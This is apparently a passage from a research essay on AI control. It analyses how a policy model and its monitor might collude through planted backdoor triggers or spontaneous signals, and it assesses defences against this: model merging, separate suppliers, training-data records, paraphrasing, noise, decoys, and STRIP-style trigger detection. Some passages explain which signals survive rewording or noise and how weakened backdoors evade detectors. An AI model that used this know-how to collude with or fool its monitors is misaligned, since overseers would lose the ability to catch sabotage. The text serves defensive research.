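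The researchers also tried three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure. The table gives the mean score before and after they poisoned the evaluator. The figure in brackets is the attack success rate, which here means the share of answers that received a 5 after the poisoning.

| Access to the evaluator's training | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
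|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 (1.25%) | 1.55 → 1.24 (0%) | 1.39 → 1.34 (0%) |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 (25%) | 2.38 → 4.62 (85%) | 1.38 → 1.70 (10%) |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 (93.8%) | 1.77 → 4.00 (62.5%) | 1.77 → 4.71 (87.5%) |

With full access and a rare word, the mean score rose from 1.51 to 4.90 out of 5. The answers were still poor. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model used as an outside judge, gave them an average of 1.61.

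Minimal access gave the attacker very little. The rare word raised the mean score by about a point, which the paper's abstract describes as 20% inflation, but only one answer in 80 received top marks. The other two triggers did not help. If the payroll company approved only changes that scored 4 or more, hardly any of the attacker's changes would get through.

This seems to conflict with the result from Souly and colleagues, whose attacker also needed only to place text in the training data. The results probably differ because their attacker wrote the whole document and so controlled both the trigger and the response. The weakest attacker in BadJudge controls only the trigger, because someone else supplies the score. Poisoning the public web may therefore be a poor way to attack a monitor that learns from other people's verdicts.

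The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The untampered evaluator's mean scores for the style trigger range from 1.55 to 2.38 across the three rows, so some of the variation is probably noise. Noise might also partly explain why the style trigger did better than the rare word under partial access but worse under full access.

Tong and colleagues also measured how often the evaluator gave the same score as GPT-4o mini to answers without a trigger. Before the attack it did so 42.5% of the time, which is low for a judge. After the full-access attack, the figure was 45.0% with the rare word, 33.8% with the style and 25.0% with the sentence structure. The triggers that a human reader would be less likely to notice did more damage to the evaluator's ordinary scoring, which gives its operator another chance to notice that something is wrong.

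The attack also worked in most other variations. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the evaluator still gave top marks 76% or 81% of the time (the paper reports both figures). Evaluators from the Qwen and Llama families were also vulnerable, with attack success rates of 90.0% and 78.8%. When the evaluator had to choose the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the rare word raised the candidate's win rate from 22.5% to 95.0% under full access. When the signal was style or sentence structure, the candidate won less often than before.

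Another test targeted a model much more like a monitor, a guardrail that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised its error rate on triggered prompts from 45.0% to 82.9% (the figure in the paper's results table; the abstract gives 89%). Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%, so routine testing would have shown nothing unusual. However, the starting error rate was already high, so some of the final errors would have happened without an attack.

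### Averaging the backdoor away

Tong and colleagues also found a defence that worked strikingly well in one setting. Model merging combines two models that share a base by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

Merging the evaluator that gave scores with the one that compared pairs of answers cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 0% for the rare-word trigger under full access, and the mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62. The merged model's agreement with GPT-4o mini rose to 53.8%, so the defence did not worsen ordinary grading.

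Their explanation is that averaging dilutes the backdoor. But both merged models had a backdoor, so neither supplied clean weights to dilute the other's. Perhaps the models had learned the backdoor in different forms, since one had to produce a high score and the other had to pick a winner.

Merging worked much less well for comparing pairs. It reduced the attack's success rate from 95.0% to 58.8% under full access, but under minimal access the rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2%. The tests covered only rare-word triggers, so they don't show whether merging would remove a trigger based on style or sentence structure.

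Merging would probably fail against an implant in the base model. Write the tampered base as $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the implant, and let fine-tuning add $a$ to one model and $b$ to the other. If fine-tuning leaves the implant alone, the average is

$$\frac{(\theta_0+\delta+a)+(\theta_0+\delta+b)}{2}=\theta_0+\delta+\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Averaging halves what each model learned separately but leaves $\delta$ unchanged. The method suits a defender whose models share a clean base and acquired their backdoors later.

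BadJudge is good evidence that an attacker can build the monitor's half of a planted signal, at least in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence about the policy model's half. The candidate model included its trigger in every answer, so it never had to work out which answers needed it. Anyone comparing a few answers might also have spotted the rare word they all contained. The candidate was also just a mediocre assistant receiving inflated grades, rather than a model hiding sabotage from an evaluator told to look for it.

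### Buying the monitor elsewhere

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work. They argue that if one developer's model is compromised, the others' models will still be trustworthy.

Getting the two models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't compromise both, but it can make this less likely. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any given supplier. If both models come from one supplier, the attacker has a 10% chance of compromising both models. If they come from two suppliers and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance falls to $0.1\times 0.1=1\%$.

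The obvious objection is that different suppliers often use the same ingredients. They collect text from the same public web and may buy data from the same contractors. Two vendors may even have fine-tuned the same freely available base model. Let $c$ be the chance that the attacker compromises something both suppliers depend on, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances of compromising each one separately. Then

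$$P(\text{both})=c+(1-c)\,p_1p_2.$$

With $c=3\%$ and the other two at 10%, the result is about 4%. Separate sourcing still cuts the risk by more than half, but the shared ingredient accounts for about three quarters of what remains. Checking what the first two suppliers have in common would therefore help much more than finding a third.

The independence assumption is also generous to the defender. An intelligence service that can break into one well-defended company can probably break into another.

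Using two suppliers also raises the chance that at least one model is compromised, from 10% to 19% in the example without shared ingredients. This is usually worth accepting, because one half of a planted signal is of little use without the other. However, an attacker who controls only the monitor could still have an accomplice among the company's programmers add the signal to a change by hand.

Sourcing the models separately also helps against spontaneous collusion, because models from the same family match each other's choices more often. This kind of collusion requires no break-in, so the models' similarity matters rather than the number of supply chains. A policy model that shares its weights with the monitor can also use its own reactions to predict what the monitor will notice, whereas it would have to guess with an unrelated monitor.

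It is unclear how unrelated two strong models can be. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models weakens their ability to oversee one another. Suppose the policy model overlooks 10% of a certain kind of flaw when it reviews code. An unrelated monitor with the same miss rate would miss about 10% of the flaws that the policy model overlooks, while a monitor with identical blind spots would miss all of them. Shared blind spots are not collusion, but a policy model trying to get past the monitor could exploit them without any signal.

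So having different suppliers is a poor measure of how separate two models are, for both planted signals and spontaneous collusion. To assess the risk of planted signals, the buyer needs to know which data, contractors and base models the suppliers share. Assessing the risk of spontaneous collusion also requires testing how similarly the two models behave, because the buyer can't fully predict that from what went into them.

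### What training records can do

A buyer can compare what went into two models only if their developers kept records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record where each piece of training data came from, how they changed it and, if an AI wrote it, which model. Developers would keep these records in storage that nobody can edit without detection, and would require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They should also compute a hash of the finished model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and check regularly that the model they are running still matches it. This would expose a swapped model, but it doesn't work during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly.

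Forethought sorts a company's possible precautions into three plans. Under Plan A, the company stops anyone from swapping a widely used model or its prompt, audits the finished model for hidden behaviour, and tracks all of the model's training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B leaves out the data tracking, and Plan C keeps only the audit.

According to the note, from January 2026, the leading AI companies were probably at Plan C at the time. An attacker facing Plan C has little reason to poison data, because it is easier to train a tampered model openly and swap it in for one that has already passed its audit. If the company uses the same model as policy model and monitor, one swap may compromise both.

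Forethought considers Plan B a stopgap and expects it to be insufficient in the end, but still suggests giving it about 55% of additional research effort, with 40% for Plan A and 5% for Plan C. Plan B is what companies are most likely to have if very capable AI arrives within a few years. Better machine-learning methods can do almost nothing for a company that can't stop people from swapping its models.

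The records make it harder to add data without leaving a trace, but they don't show whether the data is harmful. Filtering out harmful data is difficult at this scale. If an attack needs $n$ poisoned documents to get through and the filter catches a share $f$ of them, the attacker has to supply $n/(1-f)$. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, 250 documents must get past a filter that catches 99.9%, so the attacker needs 250,000 documents, which would be only 0.00029% of the training data for a very large model. That calculation assumes the 250-document result holds for models hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. In Phantom Transfer, defenders couldn't filter out the poison even when they knew exactly how the attacker had placed it.

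The records are more useful once someone has found a problem. An investigator who discovers a backdoor in the payroll company's policy model could look up which data both models were trained on and retrain the monitor without it. If both suppliers had bought from the same contractor, the investigator would know to investigate that contractor next.

Spontaneous collusion has no culprit, but the records can still show what the two models had in common, such as a style guide that appeared in both sets of training data. They also help an investigator decide whether the collusion was planted or spontaneous. However, a record with no sign of tampering would be weak evidence that nobody had planted the signal, because poisoned data can look harmless.

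## Does paraphrasing remove the signal?

A company that can't tell whether anyone has planted a signal can still try to destroy any signal before the output reaches the monitor. The usual method is paraphrasing, in which a trusted model (the rewriter) rewords the policy model's output and the monitor receives only the new version. Round-trip translation is a simpler variant, in which software translates the text into another language, such as German, and then back into English.

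In the terms of the prisoners' problem, the rewriter is an active warden. With $P$ for the rewriter and the earlier notation for the rest, the defender hopes that

$$M(P(y+s))=\text{flag}.$$

Paraphrasing works only if the rewriter removes the signal $s$ but keeps whatever makes $y$ harmful, and if the monitor reviews honestly once the signal is gone. It therefore does not help against monitors like the ones Rivera and colleagues trained, which responded to the misbehaviour itself, because a faithful rewriter preserves the misbehaviour.

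### One passage at four levels

Suppose the policy model attaches this harmless note to a payroll change:

Overtime pay now rounds to the nearest cent. We ran the new version on the March payroll, and all 412 payslips came out right.

A rewriter might return:

> The system now rounds overtime to the closest cent. A test on March's payroll gave correct results for all 412 payslips.

The paraphrase changed many of the words, so a signal that depended on "nearest" or "came out right" is gone. But it kept "overtime", "cent", "March" and "412", because they have no good substitutes.

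The sentence structure has changed less. The second sentence lost its "and", but the note still has two sentences in the same order. Translation software would probably keep more of the structure, since it tends to translate one sentence at a time.

The style has moved from chatty to slightly formal. How far it moves depends on the rewriter's habits and instructions. A model told to write plain, neutral prose would remove most distinctive styles, while one told only to keep the meaning might imitate the original style.

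Paraphrasing preserves all of the content, and the content can carry a signal. The policy model could have tested its change on any month's payroll, so its choice of March could be a signal to the monitor. A rewriter can't change March to April without making the note false.

### Results for planted triggers

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, tested round-trip translation against several kinds of trigger, as a baseline for their own detector. Their backdoored chatbots refused harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger. Such a chatbot is much like a tampered monitor, because both read a text and stop guarding against harm if it contains the trigger.

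The researchers translated each request into German and back, gave the chatbot both versions, and measured how much its two answers differed in meaning. If translation breaks the trigger, the chatbot complies with the original and refuses the translated version, so a large difference suggests a trigger was present. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered request scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The figures in brackets are the share of triggered requests caught when the test is allowed to falsely flag 5% of ordinary requests.

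| Trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 86.2% (56%) | 82.2% (49%) | 84.7% (25%) |
| Phrase | 77.0% (24%) | 82.4% (31%) | 83.9% (29%) |
| Long text | 99.3% (99%) | 95.2% (70%) | 94.3% (55%) |
| Sentence structure | 65.5% | – | – |

Long triggers were the easiest to detect, probably because translation has more chances to change something in them. Triggers based on sentence structure were the hardest, which fits the example above, but that row covers only one model and one trigger.

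These are a detector's scores and don't measure the share of triggers that translation removed. They also depend on how much translation changes the answers to ordinary requests. The choice of harmful requests made a large difference too, with one backdoored model scoring 67.1% on the first set and 98.2% on the second. On the second set, the test caught none of the word or phrase triggers in Mistral at the 5% false-alarm rate, even though the AUROC was above 80%.

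A payroll company could use the same comparison by showing the monitor the original and reworded versions of each change and looking for cases where it approves the original but flags the rewording. A monitor that isn't colluding will sometimes do this too, so a single case is weak evidence of collusion. A series of such cases, all on changes from the same policy model, would give an engineer good reason to look at what the rewriter had removed.

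Style triggers have had less testing. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, an older defence that looks for words that make a text much less predictable. ONION flagged 78.5–83% of passages with a trigger word but only 0–11% of passages rewritten in one of six styles. It flagged several of the styles no more often than clean passages, of which it flagged 1.5–3%.

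Wei and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing, so how well it removes a style trigger is still an open question. The ONION result doesn't show that paraphrasing would fail, because ONION looks for single odd words and a style trigger isn't contained in any one word. Paraphrasing changes the whole passage.

### Results for signals that nobody planted

Paraphrasing is harder to test on spontaneous signals because researchers have few natural examples. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) instead built the strongest codes they could, reasoning that if paraphrasing defeated these, it should also defeat any code a model invented for itself. A model answered a question while hiding a message in its answer, a rewriter rephrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. In most of the tests, GPT-4 hid the message and the weaker GPT-3.5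 rephrased the answer.

Paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the codes that most damaged the answers' quality still conveyed more than 1 bit.

Three bits per kilobyte is far too little for a model to hide a chain of reasoning, which was the researchers' concern, but a collusion signal needs far fewer bits. In principle "approve this" is one bit, but half of all ordinary changes would contain a one-bit signal by accident. The signal would be useless, because the monitor would approve half of everyone's bad changes. For a signal to appear by accident in only one in a thousand changes, it has to carry about $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a change of three or four kilobytes has room for that.

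That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers estimated capacity from how often the whole message arrived intact. For a long message of $n$ bits that arrives with frequency $f$, the capacity is roughly $fn$, so a 30-bit message that gets through one time in fifteen counts as 2 bits. The codes that exceeded 1 bit used 30-bit messages. A policy model whose signal failed fourteen times out of fifteen would soon be caught.

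The set-up is also harder to apply to spontaneous collusion, because the encoder and decoder had agreed on their code beforehand, as a planted pair would have. Roger and Greenblatt say this may overstate what models could manage unaided, though they also worry that heavily trained future models might find codes that people wouldn't think of.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that many word-level messages and most content-level ones could survive plain rewording. In one set of tests, 89–99% of the content-level messages were still readable after plain rewording, compared with 20–41% when the rewriter knew which feature to even out.

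Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, went a step further and trained a rewriter for the job. They first used rewards to teach a model to keep track of coin flips in codewords. Then they measured how much its written reasoning helped a reader who knew the code ($I_{\text{rec}}$) and one who didn't ($I_{\text{sen}}$). The normalised steganographic gap is

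$$\widetilde{\Delta}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

A gap of 0 means both readers gain equally, and a gap of 1 means the outsider gains nothing. Here the reasoning raised the insider's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The gap was 0.92, so the outsider gained only about 4 points. A rewriter trained only to preserve the answer left most of the gap in place, while one also rewarded for shrinking the gap nearly closed it.

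The rewriter translated the code into plain language, which raised the outsider's gain. The insider could still use the text as before, because the training penalised any rewording that changed the insider's answer. This is very useful to a person or trusted model reading the same text as the monitor, but it doesn't stop the monitor from colluding. A colluding monitor that receives "please approve this" in plain English may still approve. To prevent this, a company would have to train its rewriter to delete the hidden message, or have someone other than the monitor read the result.

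There is some evidence that at least one model didn't hide information in its wording. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The researchers paraphrased its scratchpads, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and trained a model on the new versions. Performance didn't drop, although it should have if the original wording had carried useful hidden steps.

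Anwar and colleagues point out several ways such a test could mislead. Performance could hold up despite hidden reasoning, either because the code survives rewording or because the newly trained model never learns to read it. Performance could also drop without hidden reasoning if the rewriter leaves out a legitimate step. In any case, a model with no private code for its own reasoning can still recognise a conspicuous choice in another model's work.

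### What rewording breaks

Ordinary prose keeps most of its quality when reworded. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, answers to general requests lost 8% on the quality measure. Solutions to maths problems lost very little, and GPT-4's solutions kept nearly all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own after GPT-3.5 reworded them.

Code is much harder to paraphrase. A rewriter may identify the order of two function calls as a possible signal, but determining whether they can be safely swapped requires a deep understanding of the program. It may also identify a large prime number in cryptographic code as a possible signal but be unable to generate another. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices of this kind and adopting coding standards that leave fewer choices open. A conventional tool can also rename variables, standardise the layout and remove comments without changing what the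 program does. This removes much of the signal carried by wording and style, but the monitor also loses the explanations in the comments.

A more serious problem with rewording code is that the rewriter may repair it. Suppose the policy model hides a subtle flaw in a payroll program's overtime calculation. The rewriter, a weaker model, misses the flaw and writes the calculation as it was presumably meant to work. The monitor then approves the corrected program, but the company runs the flawed original. The company could run the reworded program instead, but it would then be relying on the weaker model to write its payroll software.

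Exact details matter outside code too. If a note quotes an error log, a small change to the quotation can destroy the evidence the monitor needs. A judge that grades writing for clarity can't grade a text from a paraphrase of it. So the company has to keep the originals, and some of its monitors have to read them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's Gemini models from hostile instructions in the text they read, lists some practical drawbacks of paraphrasing. Complicated inputs lose detail. Every input needs an extra model call, and the main model has to wait for it. The rewriter may also refuse to reword text it considers harmful, which is likely to happen with the outputs that are most important to monitor. A refusal is still useful information, and the company could send those cases to an engineer.

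### Who checks the rewriter?

The rewriter has to be a model the company trusts. Roger and Greenblatt want it to be too weak to read the hidden message and deliberately keep it, but the Gemini report warns that a weaker rewriter may miss details. This conflict gets worse as the gap grows between the best models and the ones a company can trust.

A tampered rewriter would be worse than none because it could add the planted signal to any text it processes. The attacker would then no longer need the policy model to emit the signal. If the rewriter and the monitor share a compromised base model, a single implant might cause the rewriter to add the signal and the monitor to respond to it.

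Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning wouldn't rule out a signal from the rewriter itself. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that subliminal learning works through faithful paraphrases too. They had a teacher model that loved a particular animal reword sentences on other subjects, discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and trained a student on the rest. When the animal was a dolphin, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points compared with a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. It rose by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was much smaller for wolves and elephants, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that a liking for tigers also transferred through paraphrases in a Llama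 model.

These effects come from training, and a monitor that only reads a paraphrase isn't training on it. But a company might well save the paraphrases and train its next monitor on them. A biased paraphraser could then affect a monitor that had never seen the policy model's original text.

### Does it matter who chose the signal?

A paraphraser has no information about where a signal came from, so whether it removes the signal should depend on the level of the text that carries it, such as word choice, and not on whether the signal was planted. If a planted signal and a spontaneous one both consist of the same unusual word, the paraphraser will remove both or neither.

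Still, the makers differ in how well they can choose the level. Let $s_\ell$ be the chance that a signal at level $\ell$ survives rewording. An attacker who expects a rewriter can pick the level with the highest $s_\ell$ and train both models on it. Two models acting on their own have to match on the level as well as the signal. If $r_\ell$ is the chance that they agree on a signal at level $\ell$, they succeed with probability

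$$\sum_\ell r_\ell s_\ell \le A\max_\ell s_\ell,$$

where $A=\sum_\ell r_\ell$ is the overall chance that they agree. The right-hand side is the attacker's success rate multiplied by $A$.

Suppose that 10% of word-level signals and 90% of content-level signals survive paraphrasing. A well-trained planted signal at the content level then gets through 90% of the time. The earlier pair of models, which agreed 28% of the time, would succeed in about 3% of attempts if both used words and 25% if both used content. If each model chose a level at random, with equal odds, they would choose the same level only half the time and succeed in 7% of attempts.

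The attacker's advantage may be smaller than this. Roger and Greenblatt note that a defender can train the rewriter after the suspect model's weights are fixed, so a signal that survived an earlier rewriter may not survive the new one. Signals at the higher levels can also be harder to train. In BadJudge, this was true of sentence structure, but not style, for the attacker with partial access. A content-level signal also has to fit the task, and a payroll change, for example, offers a limited number of harmless facts to choose from.

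Models that collude spontaneously may also have an advantage over the coin-flipping pair. Their favourites in the matching games, such as chocolate and Saturday night, were choices of content. If they do the same in payroll code, the first signal they try will already be in the content, which rewording preserves. Telling them about the rewriter could even help them, because each could predict that the other would avoid signals that depend only on wording.

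The defender's best defence against a content-level signal is to tell the rewriter which features to flatten. How well this works depends heavily on where the signal came from. A defender who has sampled the policy model can list its favourite signals. In the earlier example, the top two accounted for 25 of the 28 percentage points of agreement. If targeted rewording let through 20–41% of those, as it did in Zhou and May's tests, and had no effect on the others, the pair's success rate would fall from 28% to somewhere between 8% and 13%. A signal that an attacker drew at random would be on the rewriter's list only by chance.

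## Does jamming with noise or decoys stop the signal?

Signal jamming leaves most of the output alone and tries to make the signal too unreliable to use, whereas paraphrasing tries to remove it. The payroll company could add noise, which damages the signal before the monitor reads it, or decoys, which are copies of the signal on harmless outputs. It could also make many altered copies of one output and check whether the monitor's verdict changes less than expected, which could reveal a signal but wouldn't block it.

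### Noise

Suppose the policy model hides its signal in ten harmless either-or choices, such as which of two settings to list first. The monitor approves any change in which all ten match a pattern. Ordinary changes rarely match it by accident. Before the monitor sees the change, a formatting tool flips each choice with probability $p$.

Information theory treats each choice as a binary channel, which carries a 0 or a 1 and sometimes delivers the wrong one. The channel's capacity is the most information it can reliably carry per choice:

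$$C=1-H(p), \qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Without noise the capacity is 1 bit. At $p=0.2$ it is about 0.28 bits, and at $p=0.5$ it is zero, because the choices that arrive are independent of the ones the policy model made. Flipping more than half of them helps the colluders because it raises the capacity again. If the tool flipped every choice, the capacity would be back at 1 bit, since the monitor could flip them all back.

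At $p=0.2$, all ten choices survive only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). The models can repair the signal by repetition. The policy model makes each choice several times, and the monitor goes with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=0.104,$$

about half the original error rate. With nine copies the figure is about 2%, and the whole signal gets through 82% of the time. It now takes up 90 choices instead of ten. (A more efficient code would need fewer, but for long messages the capacity sets a floor of about 36 choices per ten bits.) At $p=0.4$, the same reliability takes about 100 copies of each choice, or 1,000 choices in all, which is probably more than a payroll change has room for.

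These results are calculated rather than measured on real models, and they favour the defender by assuming that errors fall at random. A tool that can safely flip a choice can also set it to a fixed value, which removes all the information that choice carried. Partial noise therefore comes mostly from tools that miss some choices. If a tool fully randomises 40% of the choices and misses the rest, $p$ averages 0.2. But it will tend to miss the same kinds of choice every time, and a signal confined to those would come through undamaged.

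An attacker who expects noise can decide in advance how much to repeat the signal and train both models on that. Two models colluding spontaneously have to agree on both the signal and how much to repeat it. If the earlier pair, which agreed on a signal 28% of the time, also agreed on the repetition in half of those cases, it would succeed in at most 14% of attempts. Rippin and colleagues expect covert communication to be most dangerous where agents share files, interact repeatedly or can search with tools, all of which would help spontaneously colluding models agree.

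Loose repetition might not need much agreement, though. A policy model that tends to add one kind of detail could repeat it throughout a change without planning to, and the monitor could detect the theme even if several instances were missing. The extra burden falls mainly on models that try to use an exact code.

### Decoys

Suppose that 1% of payroll changes are attacks and that every attack carries the signal, which also appears by accident in one harmless change in 1,000. The chance that a change with the signal is an attack is

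$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.001}\approx 91\%.$$

Now the company puts decoys on half of the harmless changes:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.5}\approx 2\%.$$

Far fewer decoys would still lower the chance substantially. If just 1% of harmless changes carried the signal, the chance would fall to about 50%.

This might deter a monitor that reasons about whether to collude, because the signal is no longer good evidence that a partner is asking for help. It might also deter the policy model, since a signal is worth sending only if the monitor will trust it. But the rates are made up, and the calculation shows what a careful reasoner should conclude, while a language model may act differently.

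The monitor also reads the change itself. Suppose that every attack looks suspicious to it, and so do 1% of harmless changes. Even with all those decoys, a suspicious-looking change that carries the signal has about a 67% chance of being an attack. Without any signal, that chance would be 50%. The decoys have nearly cancelled the signal, but a colluding monitor can still use its own reading of the change to pick out likely attacks.

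To make that risky too, the company would have to add the signal to items it already knows are bad. If it added nine of these for every real attack, only about 10% of the suspicious-looking changes that carry the signal would be real attacks.

A backdoored monitor approves anything that carries the signal, regardless of these odds. The company learns nothing from putting decoys on harmless changes, because the monitor should approve those anyway. But if the monitor flags a known-bad item without the signal and approves the same item with it, the company has found the backdoor.

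Decoys could even make a backdoored monitor more dangerous. In live work, changes reach the monitor unchecked, so nobody knows yet which ones are harmless. If the company adds the signal to half of them, the monitor will approve every honest mistake in that half. The company should therefore put decoys on old changes that people have already checked.

The company has to guess the signal to use decoys against it. Like targeted rewording, decoys are therefore far more useful against spontaneous collusion than against a planted signal drawn at random.

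### A verdict that doesn't move

The company can look for a trigger without knowing what it is by exploiting the trigger's robustness. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for image classifiers. An attacker who wants a trigger to work in the physical world has to make it survive changes in lighting, distance and angle. A trigger that strong tends to determine the classifier's output regardless of what else is in the picture.

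One method for detecting triggers copies an incoming image many times, blends each copy with a different ordinary image, and has the classifier label every blend. The labels vary if the original is clean, because the blends look different, but if it contains a trigger, the classifier keeps giving the attacker's chosen label. In one example, the classifier read a handwritten 8 containing a trigger as a 7 in every blend.

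The score is the average entropy of the classifier's predictions. With $N$ blends, and $q_{n,i}$ for the probability the classifier gives to label $i$ on blend $n$, it is

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i q_{n,i}\log_2 q_{n,i}.$$

A score near zero means the classifier was almost certain every time, which is suspicious when the images have been disturbed so much. When Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, fewer than 1% of triggered images got past overall.

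They also tried to beat their own method, STRIP, by training a classifier to give random labels to disturbed images that contained the trigger. The attack still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropy of clean and triggered images now overlapped. However, the entropy of clean images had become abnormally high, so a defender could still tell something was wrong with the model. A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) matched the two entropy distributions more closely and reports that STRIP would miss the resulting attack.

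Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is also ineffective against a trigger that works only on certain classes of image, because blending in other images can take the input outside those classes. A monitor's backdoor could be similarly narrow and respond to the signal only in, say, changes to tax software.

### From pictures to monitors

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP beyond images. Most payroll changes are harmless, and an honest monitor, unlike a digit classifier, should keep approving them however much harmless material the tester mixes in. Steady approval is therefore normal, and the tester learns something only by adding a disturbance that should change the verdict.

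Yi and colleagues built their detector, BEAT, on a disturbance of this kind. They joined each incoming message to a harmful request that the chatbot reliably refused. The chatbot kept refusing when the message was ordinary, but a message containing the trigger switched off its safety training, so it often stopped refusing the harmful request. BEAT samples ten replies to the harmful request alone and ten with the message added, then measures how much their opening words differ in meaning.

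The average AUROC was about 99.6%, and BEAT caught every triggered message while falsely flagging 5% of the others. Sentence-structure triggers were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 93.7% using one harmful request and 96.5% using three. An older test, which deletes words one at a time and checks whether the reply changes, scored only 44.6% on those triggers, worse than guessing. BEAT also remained effective when the researchers weakened the backdoor by using fewer poisoned training examples.

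In principle, the payroll company could do the same by attaching the policy model's latest change to an old one that the monitor always flags. If the monitor approves both, something in the new change has stopped it from flagging the old one. The company wouldn't have to guess the signal, because the policy model would have supplied it. But a code reviewer gives separate reasons for separate flaws, and a backdoor might suppress only complaints about the part that carries the signal. Yi and colleagues tested chatbots that refuse requests, so their near-perfect scores may not apply to code review.

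Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, ran STRIP on a small language model that labels prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack another model, a task closer to a monitor's. Lelle took hijacking attempts that contained the trigger, added random benign text to each, and measured the entropy of the labels. STRIP got every comparison backwards, for an AUROC of 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The untampered classifiers kept labelling the prompts as attacks, with entropies of 0.09–0.26. The backdoored ones switched between labels because the added text competed with the trigger, with entropies of 0.48–0.53.

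Counting how many disturbed prompts each classifier passed as benign separated the two groups perfectly. This is limited evidence, because each group had only three classifiers and the tester already knew the trigger. Still, the reversal means that a company applying the 2019 rule without checking it on known examples could approve its tampered monitors and discard the untampered ones.

Other results from language models are mixed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that STRIP gave a strong signal on long inputs to a backdoored model and very little on short ones. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar fixedness without disturbing the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoored model writes the attacker's chosen text with unusually high and steady confidence, so they monitor that confidence as the words appear. This would probably work better on a monitor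 that writes a stock paragraph of approval than on one that answers only "approve", since a single word leaves almost nothing to track.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) lists two more current detection methods. One checks whether a model's predictions stay consistent across a series of altered inputs. The other asks the model for its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports its answer. A monitor that approves a bad change only because it saw a planted signal might fail the second check, unless the attacker had also trained it to make up good reasons.

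Attackers can evade these tests by making a backdoor less reliable. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) shows that STRIP and three other defences for image classifiers fail when an attacker deliberately weakens a backdoor so that it works only some of the time. This is risky for a policy model, because each time the backdoor fails, the monitor will flag the bad change. Lelle also argues that a trigger that works half the time is more likely to prompt an investigation than one that always works. The policy model can reduce this risk if it can first test its changes on a private copy of the monitor, so the company should keep such copies out of the model's reach.

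### Signals that nobody planted

STRIP and BEAT both test for a trained reflex, which a monitor that colludes by reasoning might not have. If a known-bad change were attached to its partner's work, the monitor could flag that change and still approve the partner's work.

Denamganaï also disturbs messages, but he looks for a decision that changes when it shouldn't. He rewords a message and measures how much the action changes for the intended partner and for an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions or notes. In the simulated market, the difference between the two changes was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the sellers had a covert code, and about zero when they had none.

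Those sellers were given the code in their instructions, and a script wrote the messages that carried it, so the experiment provides little evidence about codes that models find for themselves. The choice of outsider also matters. If the payroll monitor's tendency to approve comes from its weights, as it would with a backdoor or a focal point that every copy of the model finds obvious, a fresh copy will have the same tendency and the difference will shrink. Denamganaï suggests trying an outsider from another provider. That would help in both cases, although two different models may react differently to wording for reasons unrelated to collusion.

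*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, manuscript, August 2026) proposes a detector for agents that belong to different organisations. The detector has no access to the agents' internals, so it combines five kinds of evidence from their records. It checks whether an agent's messages predict outcomes that they shouldn't, whether swapping the agents' identities changes the pattern, and whether the wording, timing or tool use is unusual. A threshold set on ordinary episodes keeps false alarms to 1% or 0.1%.

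The plan is to test this on simulated bidding, peer review and code review. An opponent would rewrite its code for up to eight rounds to avoid detection while still getting a minimum amount of information through. Every number in the manuscript's results tables is labeled an illustrative placeholder, so the manuscript doesn't yet show how well the detector works.

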